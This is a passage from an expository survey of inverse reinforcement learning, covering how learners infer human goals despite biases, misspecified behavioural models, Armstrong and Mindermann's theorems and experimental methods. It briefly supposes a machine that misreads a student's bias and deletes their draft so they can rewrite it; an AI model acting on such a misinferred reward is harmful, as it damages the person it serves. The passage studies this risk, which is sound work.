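The wrong drink lowers her reward by only 0.01, but a small error in the model can reverse a strong preference too. A worker with a β of 0.01 who prefers tea by a full point also takes it 50.25% of the time.

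### Why the two analyses disagree

The two groups can judge the same mistake differently. When the learner assumes a β of 1 for a worker whose β is 1.39, Hong and colleagues count a squared error of 0.15, but Skalse and Abate count no error because the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues' bound shrinks towards zero as the mistake shrinks, while Skalse and Abate's worst case stays at 0.5.

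A more important difference is how much of the reward is unknown. Hong and colleagues assume that one setting of the parameters fits the demonstrations best, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition, and object that a unique best fit is rare in practice. If any reward is possible, potential shaping changes the parameters without changing the probability of any action. The curves are flat in that direction, so c is zero, the bound of (2/c) × D is infinite, and the optimistic theorem guarantees no more than the pessimistic ones.

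In Hong and colleagues' grids, however, the learner could adjust only the reward for the goal, so it could not add any shaping. In an extreme case given by Skalse and Abate, the learner knows that only one transition carries any reward, and a wrong discount factor does no harm because it does not affect which policies are best. More generally, a guarantee that holds within a limited set of rewards is useful if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the learner searches only there.

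A nearly correct behavioural model is most useful when the designers already know most of the reward, as they might for a robot that has to learn how much one person minds noise. It is much less useful when the learner starts with no knowledge of the reward. Limiting the possible rewards is also risky, because if the true reward lies outside the chosen set, the learner can only infer a wrong one.

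Designers can estimate the curvature c to find which parts of a reward are vulnerable. Villin and colleagues estimate it for each available environment when they decide where to ask for the next demonstration. The curvature is zero for potential shaping and for unreachable states, and their method also keeps random variation in the demonstrations from shifting the reward estimate in those directions.

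Villin and colleagues' guarantee for slightly mistaken demonstrators holds only if a reward close to the true one explains their behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that almost the same condition applies to a learner that assumes noisy rationality. The learner infers a reward within STARC distance ε of the true one exactly when the demonstrator behaves like a noisily rational person whose reward is within ε of the true one. Someone who slightly overrates tea meets this condition for a small ε. The worker who fetches tea for a colleague who prefers coffee does not, because the reward that explains her behaviour is the opposite of the one she is trying to serve.

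Two other papers from 2026 simulate how such errors change as data accumulate. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, the learner sees comparisons instead of demonstrations and has to estimate a situation it cannot fully observe. More comparisons reduced the random error in the inferred reward but did not remove the error caused by wrong estimates of the situation. Larger mistakes in those estimates generally led to larger errors in the reward.

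In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), the demonstrator is still learning which of four options is best, and the observer makes a wrong assumption about how uncertain the demonstrator was at the start. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, because the demonstrator's starting beliefs influenced their choices less and less. The observer knew the exact probability of every choice, so the errors came only from the wrong assumption.

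## Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

So far, the learner has started with a behavioural model, right or wrong. With enough observations, it might seem able to infer the model too, including that the hiker looks only two steps ahead or that Bob is addicted. Then nobody would have to supply a theory of how people err.

In 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the most favourable version of this task, the *easy goal inference problem*. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considered the problem wide open, and very hard even for simple decisions in a toy world.

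### Why better prediction is not enough

A complete table predicts the hiker perfectly, but a machine that acts on those predictions will pass up distant summits exactly as often as the hiker does. Christiano points out that a more accurate model can only make the machine a better imitator, at best a perfect one. To outperform the hiker, the machine has to know which choices to correct, and that requires a model of the hiker's mistakes. Christiano therefore treats the error model as the main part of the problem.

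Standard machine learning methods can't supply an error model, because they score models by how well they predict. A model in which the hiker overlooks distant summits and one in which the hiker dislikes long walks may predict the same choices and so get the same score. Christiano also doubts that writing an error model by hand would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from many interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than from a rational agent with some noise added.

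Christiano concedes that existing methods work in narrow domains such as driving, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Those conditions probably don't hold for designing a city, running a company or setting public policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is also clearly powerful when a machine only has to match an expert, but problems arise when people want the machine to do better than any expert they can find.

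### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalised this concern as theorems in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, p(R) = π. The learner knows π and the environment perfectly, and has to find p and R. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name the first.

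Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof uses a planner that follows π whatever the reward. So even a complete record of behaviour rules out no reward function. If the learner knows the behavioural model, behaviour can determine the reward up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains. Demonstrations in varied environments reduce the ambiguity that an optimal demonstrator leaves, but they don't help when the planner is unknown, because the complete policy already covers every environment.

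The second result shows how much regret this ignorance can cause. If R is a possible reward, so is −R, and a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Its regrets under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Suppose a machine must choose between two paths whose rewards could each be anything from −1 to 1. Always taking the same path risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no policy can reduce it further. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for machines that observe a corrupted version of their reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann extended it to corrupted behaviour.

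The hiker again chooses between the viewpoint and the summit at two forks. The viewpoint is one step from each fork, while the summit is four steps from the far fork and two from the near one. The hiker goes to the viewpoint at the far fork and the summit at the near one. All five explanations below predict these choices. The last column gives the choices of a machine that adopts each explanation's reward and plans perfectly, with a discount factor of 0.9.

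| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Machine's choice at far fork / near fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | Looks two steps ahead for the best outcome | Viewpoint 2, summit 10 | Summit / summit |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Takes the hiker's paths whatever the reward | 0 for everything | No preference / no preference |
| Greedy planner | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the hiker's path, 0 for the other | Viewpoint / summit |
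| Greedy pair, doubly negated | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the hiker's path, 0 for the other | Summit / viewpoint |
| Sensible pair, doubly negated | Looks two steps ahead for the worst outcome | Viewpoint −2, summit −10 | Viewpoint / viewpoint |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs *degenerate*. With the indifferent planner, the hiker acts by rote and wants nothing. With the greedy planner, the hiker wants to take each action for its own sake, and so never makes a mistake. In the doubly negated version, the hiker wants to do anything except what they do, and fails every time. The last row keeps the hiker's two-step foresight but reverses what the hiker wants.

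### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

1. A program that describes a planner and a reward can apply one to the other and so produce the policy. No pair that fits the behaviour can therefore be much shorter to describe than the policy itself.
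2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the first, the instructions are "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and "the reward is zero".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair can be.
4. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the sensible pair and its opposite have nearly the same length.

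These steps depend on the programming language. In a language where the symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair, no other pair is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping both signs add at most c bits, for some small c. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. But a language with a very short name for the sensible pair would already contain the human judgement that the learner is supposed to discover.

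A reviewer of the version submitted to the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) pointed out that the size of c also matters. A common way to favour simple explanations is to halve a candidate's prior probability for every extra bit in its description. If the double negation adds 10 bits, the sensible pair starts out about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. In another language, the opposite pair may have the advantage. Control engineers, for example, usually describe a task by a cost to minimise, and a language designed for that might express the negated pair more briefly.

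The argument also works only if the sensible pair is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Suppose the sensible pair is 1,000 bits longer than the policy and the zero-reward pair is 20 bits longer. The prior then favours zero reward by 2⁹⁸⁰ to 1. But the shortest program for the hiker's behaviour may work by running the sensible planner on the sensible reward, in which case the prior favours the sensible pair by about a million to 1. No observation can change either ratio, because both pairs predict everything the hiker does.

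Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and give three arguments for this. One is that a sensible pair has to specify every bias exactly. In an experiment on *anchoring*, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the sensible pair is long, but a complete description of a person's behaviour has to include these effects too, and is also long.

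Their second argument, which is stronger, is that people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are mistaken. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. Within a single culture, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If observers can agree on what someone does and still disagree about which parts are errors, then judging what counts as an error requires information that isn't in the behaviour. The NIPS reviewer at first called this assumption unjustified, but found the explanation in the reply to the review convincing.

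The third argument is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule that separates goals from errors and have not found one. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has written down a complete description of a person's behaviour either.

Physicists have a similar problem in separating the laws of nature from the starting conditions. They expect the real laws to be shorter than a list of everything that ever happens, although such a list could serve as a "law" that needs no starting conditions. The shortest account of a person's behaviour might likewise contain their real goals. We don't know whether it does, so the claim that simplicity favours absurd explanations is less secure than the theorem that such explanations can't be ruled out from behaviour alone.

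Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the zero-reward pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would still allow a new degenerate pair that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

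### Do the absurd explanations matter in practice?

A commenter objected to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, that nobody would build a machine on the assumption that people want nothing. That morning, the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The negated rewards favour the stabbing, and the zero reward ranks the two actions equally, so this one choice seemed enough to discard them.

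The choice rules them out only if we assume that the sandwich was the better option for the commenter. Behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption about the commenter's rationality, but it is very easy to accept, and a similar one works for the hiker. If we assume that the hiker chose well at the near fork, where both destinations were within view, we can rule out three of the four wrong rewards in the table. The remaining one is the greedy planner's reward, which leads a machine to copy the hiker.

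Armstrong replied that many other wrong rewards would remain, and that ruling them all out amounts to specifying the right one by hand. The hiker example supports this reply. A perfect planner who values the viewpoint at 2 and the summit at 2.5 makes the same two choices as the short-sighted hiker. At the far fork, the viewpoint is worth 1.8 to this planner and the summit 0.9⁴ × 2.5, or about 1.64. At the near fork, the summit is worth 0.81 × 2.5, or about 2.03. This explanation is not absurd, and a machine that accepts it will repeat the hiker's mistake at the far fork.

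The commenter thought that further simple tests would make harmful rewards rare enough, while Armstrong wanted to see the tests written out. Another commenter suggested accepting only simple rewards that people pursue much better than chance, but then noticed that this rule tends to pick out simple instrumental subgoals (things people pursue only as a means to something else), such as maximising entropy.

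A different NIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without any experiments on people. The reviewer wrote that researchers already knew their methods might not recover the true reward, and that the methods still performed well enough. That reply is fair for the narrow domains that Christiano had set aside, where designers can check performance against a task they understand. It is less convincing for tasks in which a machine is supposed to correct human judgement, because good imitation doesn't show that the corrections are right.

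### Evidence beyond behaviour

Asking people what they want doesn't by itself separate their goals from their mistakes, because speaking is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say. An indifferent planner can produce the sentence "I wanted to reach the summit" as easily as it produces a left turn. The learner can treat the sentence as evidence of a goal only by assuming that people know what they want and usually say so truthfully. This assumption is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

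Looking inside the brain might provide evidence that behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, but she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. The two goals are exact opposites here. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she used the cards or the opponent's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose.

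This works only if the names in the code accurately describe its parts, and neurons have no such names. Armstrong's later essay *Learning human preferences* considers a learner that can see every component of a mind and how the components connect, but has no labels for them. It could label one component "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swap the labels. It could also treat both as only passing signals along, and attribute all the computation to the part that selects actions, which reproduces the indifferent planner. That labelling is simpler than a sensible one because it needs no boundary between beliefs and preferences.

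The essay proposes ruling out bad labellings by adding facts about what preferences are like. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and red faces and shouting are signs of anger. In the optimistic scenario, a few such facts let a program find the rest of the structure. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even many examples don't separate them.

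A commenter on the essay used a hockey match to give a reason for optimism. When the teams switch ends at the start of the second period, every player's behaviour changes. An observer who knows that each team wants to score in the other's net can describe this change in a few words, so attributing goals to the players can make a description of their behaviour shorter. Armstrong accepted that a machine might find the same concepts useful, and thought researchers should test this experimentally.

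### Is there a right answer to find?

Christiano suspected that advances in cognitive science were more likely to show that "what does this person want?" is not a well-defined question than to answer it. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn from a demonstrator.

Armstrong gives an example in which the learner knows the agent's entire program but still can't tell what the agent wants. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a second button instead. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second button and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it wants. The program is too simple to contain anything that would decide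 between these readings. A human brain contains far more, but the example shows that a complete causal account of an agent's behaviour doesn't always reveal its goals.

Economists have had a similar dispute. Many treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct, or "purify", the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If there is no such agent, there may be no hidden preferences to recover. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the approach by distinguishing rationality in how a person reasons from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be ones that fit together, without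 any inner agent, although this version faces two challenges.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a reward function can represent everything people care about. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom may prefer neither. They may not be indifferent either, since a small improvement to one option would not make them prefer it. A reward function has to assign one option a higher value or assign both the same value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, so a learner that has only the preferences may be unable to extend them to new options.

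*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats preferences as a result of social learning, not a cause of behaviour. It too appeals to Occam's razor. Theories of rational choice need a mechanism that maximises reward and a separate reward for each context, while this theory needs only a network that completes patterns learned from other people. If it does explain the same behaviour, Occam's razor favours an account with no underlying reward, much as it may favour the indifferent planner.

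Some inferences about goals are reasonable despite these doubts. The office worker who keeps choosing tea, says she likes it and is pleased to get it presumably likes tea on any sensible account. The accounts differ in cases like Bob's smoking, where his habits, statements and considered judgement may all conflict. The learner then needs a rule for deciding which of them counts, and it can't get that rule from his behaviour.

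### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't establish what ought to be. A learner can't acquire these assumptions from observation alone, because every observation fits the wrong assumptions too.

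They still hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will let a learner infer the rest from enough data. Noisy rationality is too strong an assumption about people and simplicity is too weak, but there are many possibilities in between. Rohin Shah and colleagues have tested some of these experimentally.

People routinely recognise what others are trying to do even when the attempt fails, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that did not come from observation alone. This suggests that usable assumptions exist, and that designers could draw on their own judgement to supply them. But people who share an assumption also share any mistake in it, so their agreement doesn't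 prove that the assumption is correct.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose *resource rationality* as a better starting point than simplicity. It assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so many apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort. A learner that assumes this can give more weight to choices people thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the degenerate explanations, but they offer no proof. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also reject an assumption in the version they discuss, that human goals are roughly those of evolution. Resource rationality fits the hiker well, since looking only two steps ahead saves effort. Its implications for Bob are less clear, because he may have had years to think about his smoking and still be in denial.

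## What extra information lets a learner infer goals and biases together?

If a learner assumes nothing about how people plan, their behaviour is consistent with every reward function. Some knowledge of how they plan, or of what they wanted on a few occasions, narrows the possible explanations. Researchers have tried several assumptions of this kind, with mixed results.

### A list of possible biases

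One option is to list the weaknesses that people plausibly have and let the learner infer which of them explain the behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes a demonstrator by how much they like each option, what they believe, whether and how they discount the future, and how random their choices are. Demonstrators who discount do so inconsistently, in either the naive or the sophisticated way. The learner computes the probability of the observed steps under each combination of these traits, which gives it a joint posterior over goals, beliefs and biases.

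In the researchers' example, a neighbourhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but near the end she turns off and eats at a doughnut shop. Had she wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer, and had she wanted the café all along, she would have kept walking. The learner infers that she is either very erratic or naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she got near them.

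A known bias can reveal preferences in other cases too. Chan and colleagues describe a person on an icy grid who can reach a reward in either of two directions but might slip into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

Some behaviour remains ambiguous. If Beth takes a long route to the café past a closed noodle shop, she may be avoiding doughnuts that she expects would tempt her, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The learner keeps both explanations and infers that she likes noodles only to the extent that she believed the shop was open.

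The researchers compared these inferences with human judgements. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Participants without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference, and the model ranked these explanations above temptation too.

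The last comparison is weaker evidence. A walker chose doughnuts on two visits out of three, but the model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. Of 50 people, 54% agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. The researchers also said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

A learner of this kind can identify only the biases on its list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that optimized this inferred reward might delete the draft so that the student could write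 it again.

### Tasks where the reward is known

A learner can infer a person's bias if it is given the person's reward on some tasks. Suppose it is given that, on one map, the summit is worth 10 to the hiker and the viewpoint 2. With β at 1, a hiker who takes everything into account has a 0.85% chance of turning left at the far fork, while one who looks only two steps ahead has an 86% chance. A single left turn therefore favours the short horizon by about 100 to 1, and the learner can account for that horizon when it infers rewards on maps where they are unknown.

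Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this idea to learn people's false beliefs about dynamics. They assume that people plan almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. They first record someone performing tasks with known rewards and search for the dynamics under which those actions would have made sense. They then use these believed dynamics, instead of the real ones, to infer rewards in new tasks.

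A single known task is not enough, because if the player always has the same target, the learner can explain every key press by supposing the player thinks all the keys lead straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule out this explanation, because the player presses different keys for different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the player expects each key to have an effect that some key really has. This helped when the player had mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, but did not reliably help when the mix-up varied from place to place.

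In one simulation, a player on a 7-by-7 grid was wrong about which direction each key moved it. Standard IRL, which assumed that the player knew the keys, failed to recover the reward. It succeeded when it used the player's beliefs about the keys, which Reddy and colleagues' program had inferred. Learning the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

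Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. Their actions would have made most sense in a slower game than the real one. Reddy and colleagues used this result to build an assistant that replaced each command with the one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

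This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistant also made the craft fly 30% slower, which might help any player. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly could also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version to save effort. A learner that mistakes slow reactions for a false belief will keep correcting for that belief even when the person has plenty of time to think. The study did not test whether the learned beliefs help to infer human players' rewards.

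The method also assumes that a player's beliefs stay the same, so its inferences would be unreliable for someone still getting used to the controls. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a mathematical analysis of demonstrators who are still learning. It assumes either that the demonstrator's average regret shrinks towards zero over time or that their choices approach noisy rationality. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and shows that no guarantee is possible for others. Neither assumption fits someone who settles into a mistake, like the worker who keeps fetching tea for a colleague who prefers coffee.

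### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner without specifying in advance what its biases might be. They used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers approximate ten rounds of the Bellman update. Given a map and a reward function, the network outputs a policy. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network until it plans as the demonstrator does, including the demonstrator's mistakes. If the network is fixed, training can instead adjust the reward until the network outputs the demonstrator's policy.

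This still needs assumptions, since otherwise the network could learn to ignore the reward or minimise it. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way on similar maps, and add one of two further assumptions.

In the *known-rewards method*, the learner knows the demonstrator's reward on some maps. The learner trains the network on 7,000 of these maps, then uses it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others.

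In the *near-optimal method*, the learner knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator plans fairly well.

1. Train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner on 7,000 maps.
2. Use it to infer provisional rewards from 8,000 real demonstrations.
3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrations better.

The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Six of the demonstrators were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners who were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where each move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues gave each inferred reward to a perfect planner and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward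 the planner earned. The table shows averages of their results.

| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Known-rewards method | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal method | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

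Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average when all four used the same kind of network. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner led to 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method.

An optimal demonstrator has no bias to learn, however, so this comparison shows only how much performance the network loses. The exact planner also did better than the learning methods with all five noise-free biased demonstrators, although it did not model their biases. It did much worse with most of the noisy ones. The conclusion therefore holds for demonstrators who make no random errors, but real people make them. The comparison includes no exact planner that handles noise well, so it does not show whether learning a bias is worthwhile for people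 who are both noisy and biased.

The tests were also easy to do well on. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner could do nearly as well as possible by identifying the single best square, going there and staying. Any demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals it, even if their route is biased. Mistaking a bias for a preference would do more harm in a task that required trade-offs.

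Without the extra assumptions, a learner can predict behaviour well but infer a nearly worthless reward. When Shah and colleagues skipped the optimal starting point and trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the possible total. Yet choosing the learner that best predicted behaviour would have selected this version. After the walls moved, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the near-optimal method and only 26% for the exact planner, whose inferred reward was the best of all. Accuracy is low throughout partly because several actions are often equally good.

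Both methods fail if people plan differently in different parts of life. Someone may be patient about money but short-sighted about health, so a learner that infers how they plan from their savings will misinterpret their food choices. The known-rewards method also fails if the reward it takes as known is wrong. If the hiker was enjoying the view but the learner assumed that only the summit mattered, the learner will mistake a real preference for bad planning. The near-optimal method is unlikely to help with someone like Bob, because it starts by assuming that he smokes because he values smoking, and nothing in his behaviour rules this out.

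*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids the approximate planner by training a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The behaviour can be suboptimal in any way, as long as the training data include similar behaviour paired with known rewards. But if people with different rewards behave identically, the model can at best reflect how common each reward was in its training data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes the assumption of near-optimality precise by giving the learner an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. The learner keeps the rewards under which the demonstrator stays within that limit. Under the hiker's true reward, going left at the far fork loses 6.56 − 1.8 = 4.76. A limit of 5 therefore keeps the true reward in the feasible set, along with many others, including the swapped reward, in which the viewpoint is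 worth 10 and the summit 2. Suppose a second demonstrator, a guide with the same aims, goes right and has a limit of 1. Going right loses 7.69 under the swapped reward, so the learner can rule that reward out.

The paper proves that the learner can recover the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator if the available behaviour is close to optimal, or if it covers enough of the possible situations, even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Both guarantees depend on the limits being correct. If someone wrongly tells the learner that the hiker loses at most 1, it will discard the true reward, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not recover it.

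### Plans that stop short

Many mistakes arise because people plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this habit into the behavioural model in their 2020 work on goal inference. Their simulated person searches for a route to a goal, guided by a rough estimate of the remaining distance. The search stops when it reaches the goal or a randomly chosen search limit. The person then follows the resulting plan, which may be partial, and makes a new one when it ends or something unexpected happens.

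The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each observed step, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step, drops unlikely ones and sometimes brings back goals it had dropped. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every possible goal. In a maze puzzle with about 100,000 states, setup took 3.3 seconds, while a standard Bayesian IRL program ran for 55 minutes without finding usable policies.

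In this puzzle, the person wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A person who looks only a few steps ahead may use a key on the first door to a gem and then have none left for the second. Eight people watched ten such attempts, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their judgements about the goal correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with a noisy-rationality model's. The researchers gave that model the paths in advance to make it usable.

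Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two other kinds of error. A person may briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, or may carry out the wrong action by accident. In one test, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words and produces "paer". Human observers recognised the goal as "pear" as soon as all the letters were in place. A noisy-rationality model gave more weight to words such as "reap", because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves. In the gem puzzle, observers recognised that the person wanted the red gem as soon as the person opened its first door, although the gem could no longer be reached. The noisy-rationality model's inference switched to a gem that was still within reach.

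The full model's judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with those of 18 people in the gem puzzle and 0.86 with those of 27 people in the spelling task. Alanqary and colleagues also tested versions of the model that each left out one kind of error. In the gem puzzle, a model without planning errors did poorly when the person planned badly, and a model without accidental actions did poorly when there were accidents. In the spelling task, models without confused goals misinterpreted the misspellings. Simpler models sometimes did slightly better when the only errors were of the kind they included. The researchers designed the episodes to contain these errors, so the results provide little evidence about how common each one is in everyday life.

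The assumptions about planning need not be exactly right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their observer on five real people, and late in each episode the goal it ranked most likely was correct 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in the spelling task. Accuracy rose when simulated people estimated distances better than the observer assumed. In the spelling task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated people used a much cruder estimate, partly because their behaviour became very erratic.

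A more serious limit is that the learner needs a short list of possible goals, between 3 and 20 in these tests. If someone deliberately spells "paer", the name of a band that is not on the list, a learner that allows for misspellings will confidently infer "pear". A list of goals is also much simpler than a reward function. These tests show whether a learner can infer which gem a person wants, but not whether it can infer how much risk or effort the gem is worth to them.

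### How economists separate preferences, beliefs and patience

Economists who use *dynamic discrete choice* models to study choices over time have to separate what people want from what they expect and how patient they are. Rawat and Rust explain why choices alone cannot do this. Choice probabilities reveal only the differences between action values in each state. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, that gives 10 numbers from which to infer 201 unknowns: 20 rewards, the discount factor and 180 probabilities that describe what the person expects each action to lead to.

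The usual solution is to add assumptions until there are only as many unknowns as numbers to determine them. Economists assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists can estimate from data. They often take the discount factor as given, and they assume that they know the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. This leaves 10 unknown rewards and 10 numbers to determine them.

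Suppose an online story has two chapters, and before each one a reader either reads on or stops for good. Stopping is the anchor action, with a reward of 0. Half the people who find the story read chapter 1, and 80% of those read chapter 2. In the economists' version of noisy rationality, with β at 1, the reward of chapter 2 is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The option of reading it is worth log(1 + e^1.39), or about 1.61, which is slightly more than the reward because a reader who has something better to do that day can still stop.

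At the start, reading and stopping are equally popular, so they must have equal value. The reward of chapter 1 plus γ × 1.61 is therefore 0. The same behaviour implies a different reward for chapter 1 depending on γ, and these rewards lead to different predictions.

| Assumed discount factor γ | Inferred reward of chapter 1 | Share who read chapter 1 if chapter 2 disappears | Share who read chapter 1 if chapter 2 improves |
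|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.45 | 19% | 65% |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 31% | 59% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, chapter 2 improves enough that 90% of those who reach it read it. Chapter 1 stays the same, so any change in how many people read it must come from looking ahead. An economist who observes such a change can estimate γ instead of assuming it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof that suitable restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor in this way, provided people have rational expectations. This condition matters because if readers don't know that chapter 2 has improved, half of them will still read chapter 1, and the economist will wrongly conclude that they never look ahead.

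A wrong anchor is equally hard to detect. Suppose readers who stop after chapter 1 keep wondering how the story ends, so stopping there is worth −1. The true reward of chapter 2 would then be 0.39 instead of 1.39, but a model with the wrong anchor would still reproduce every percentage. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always explains choices perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the rewards are right. Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits, and economists can rely on those without an anchor.

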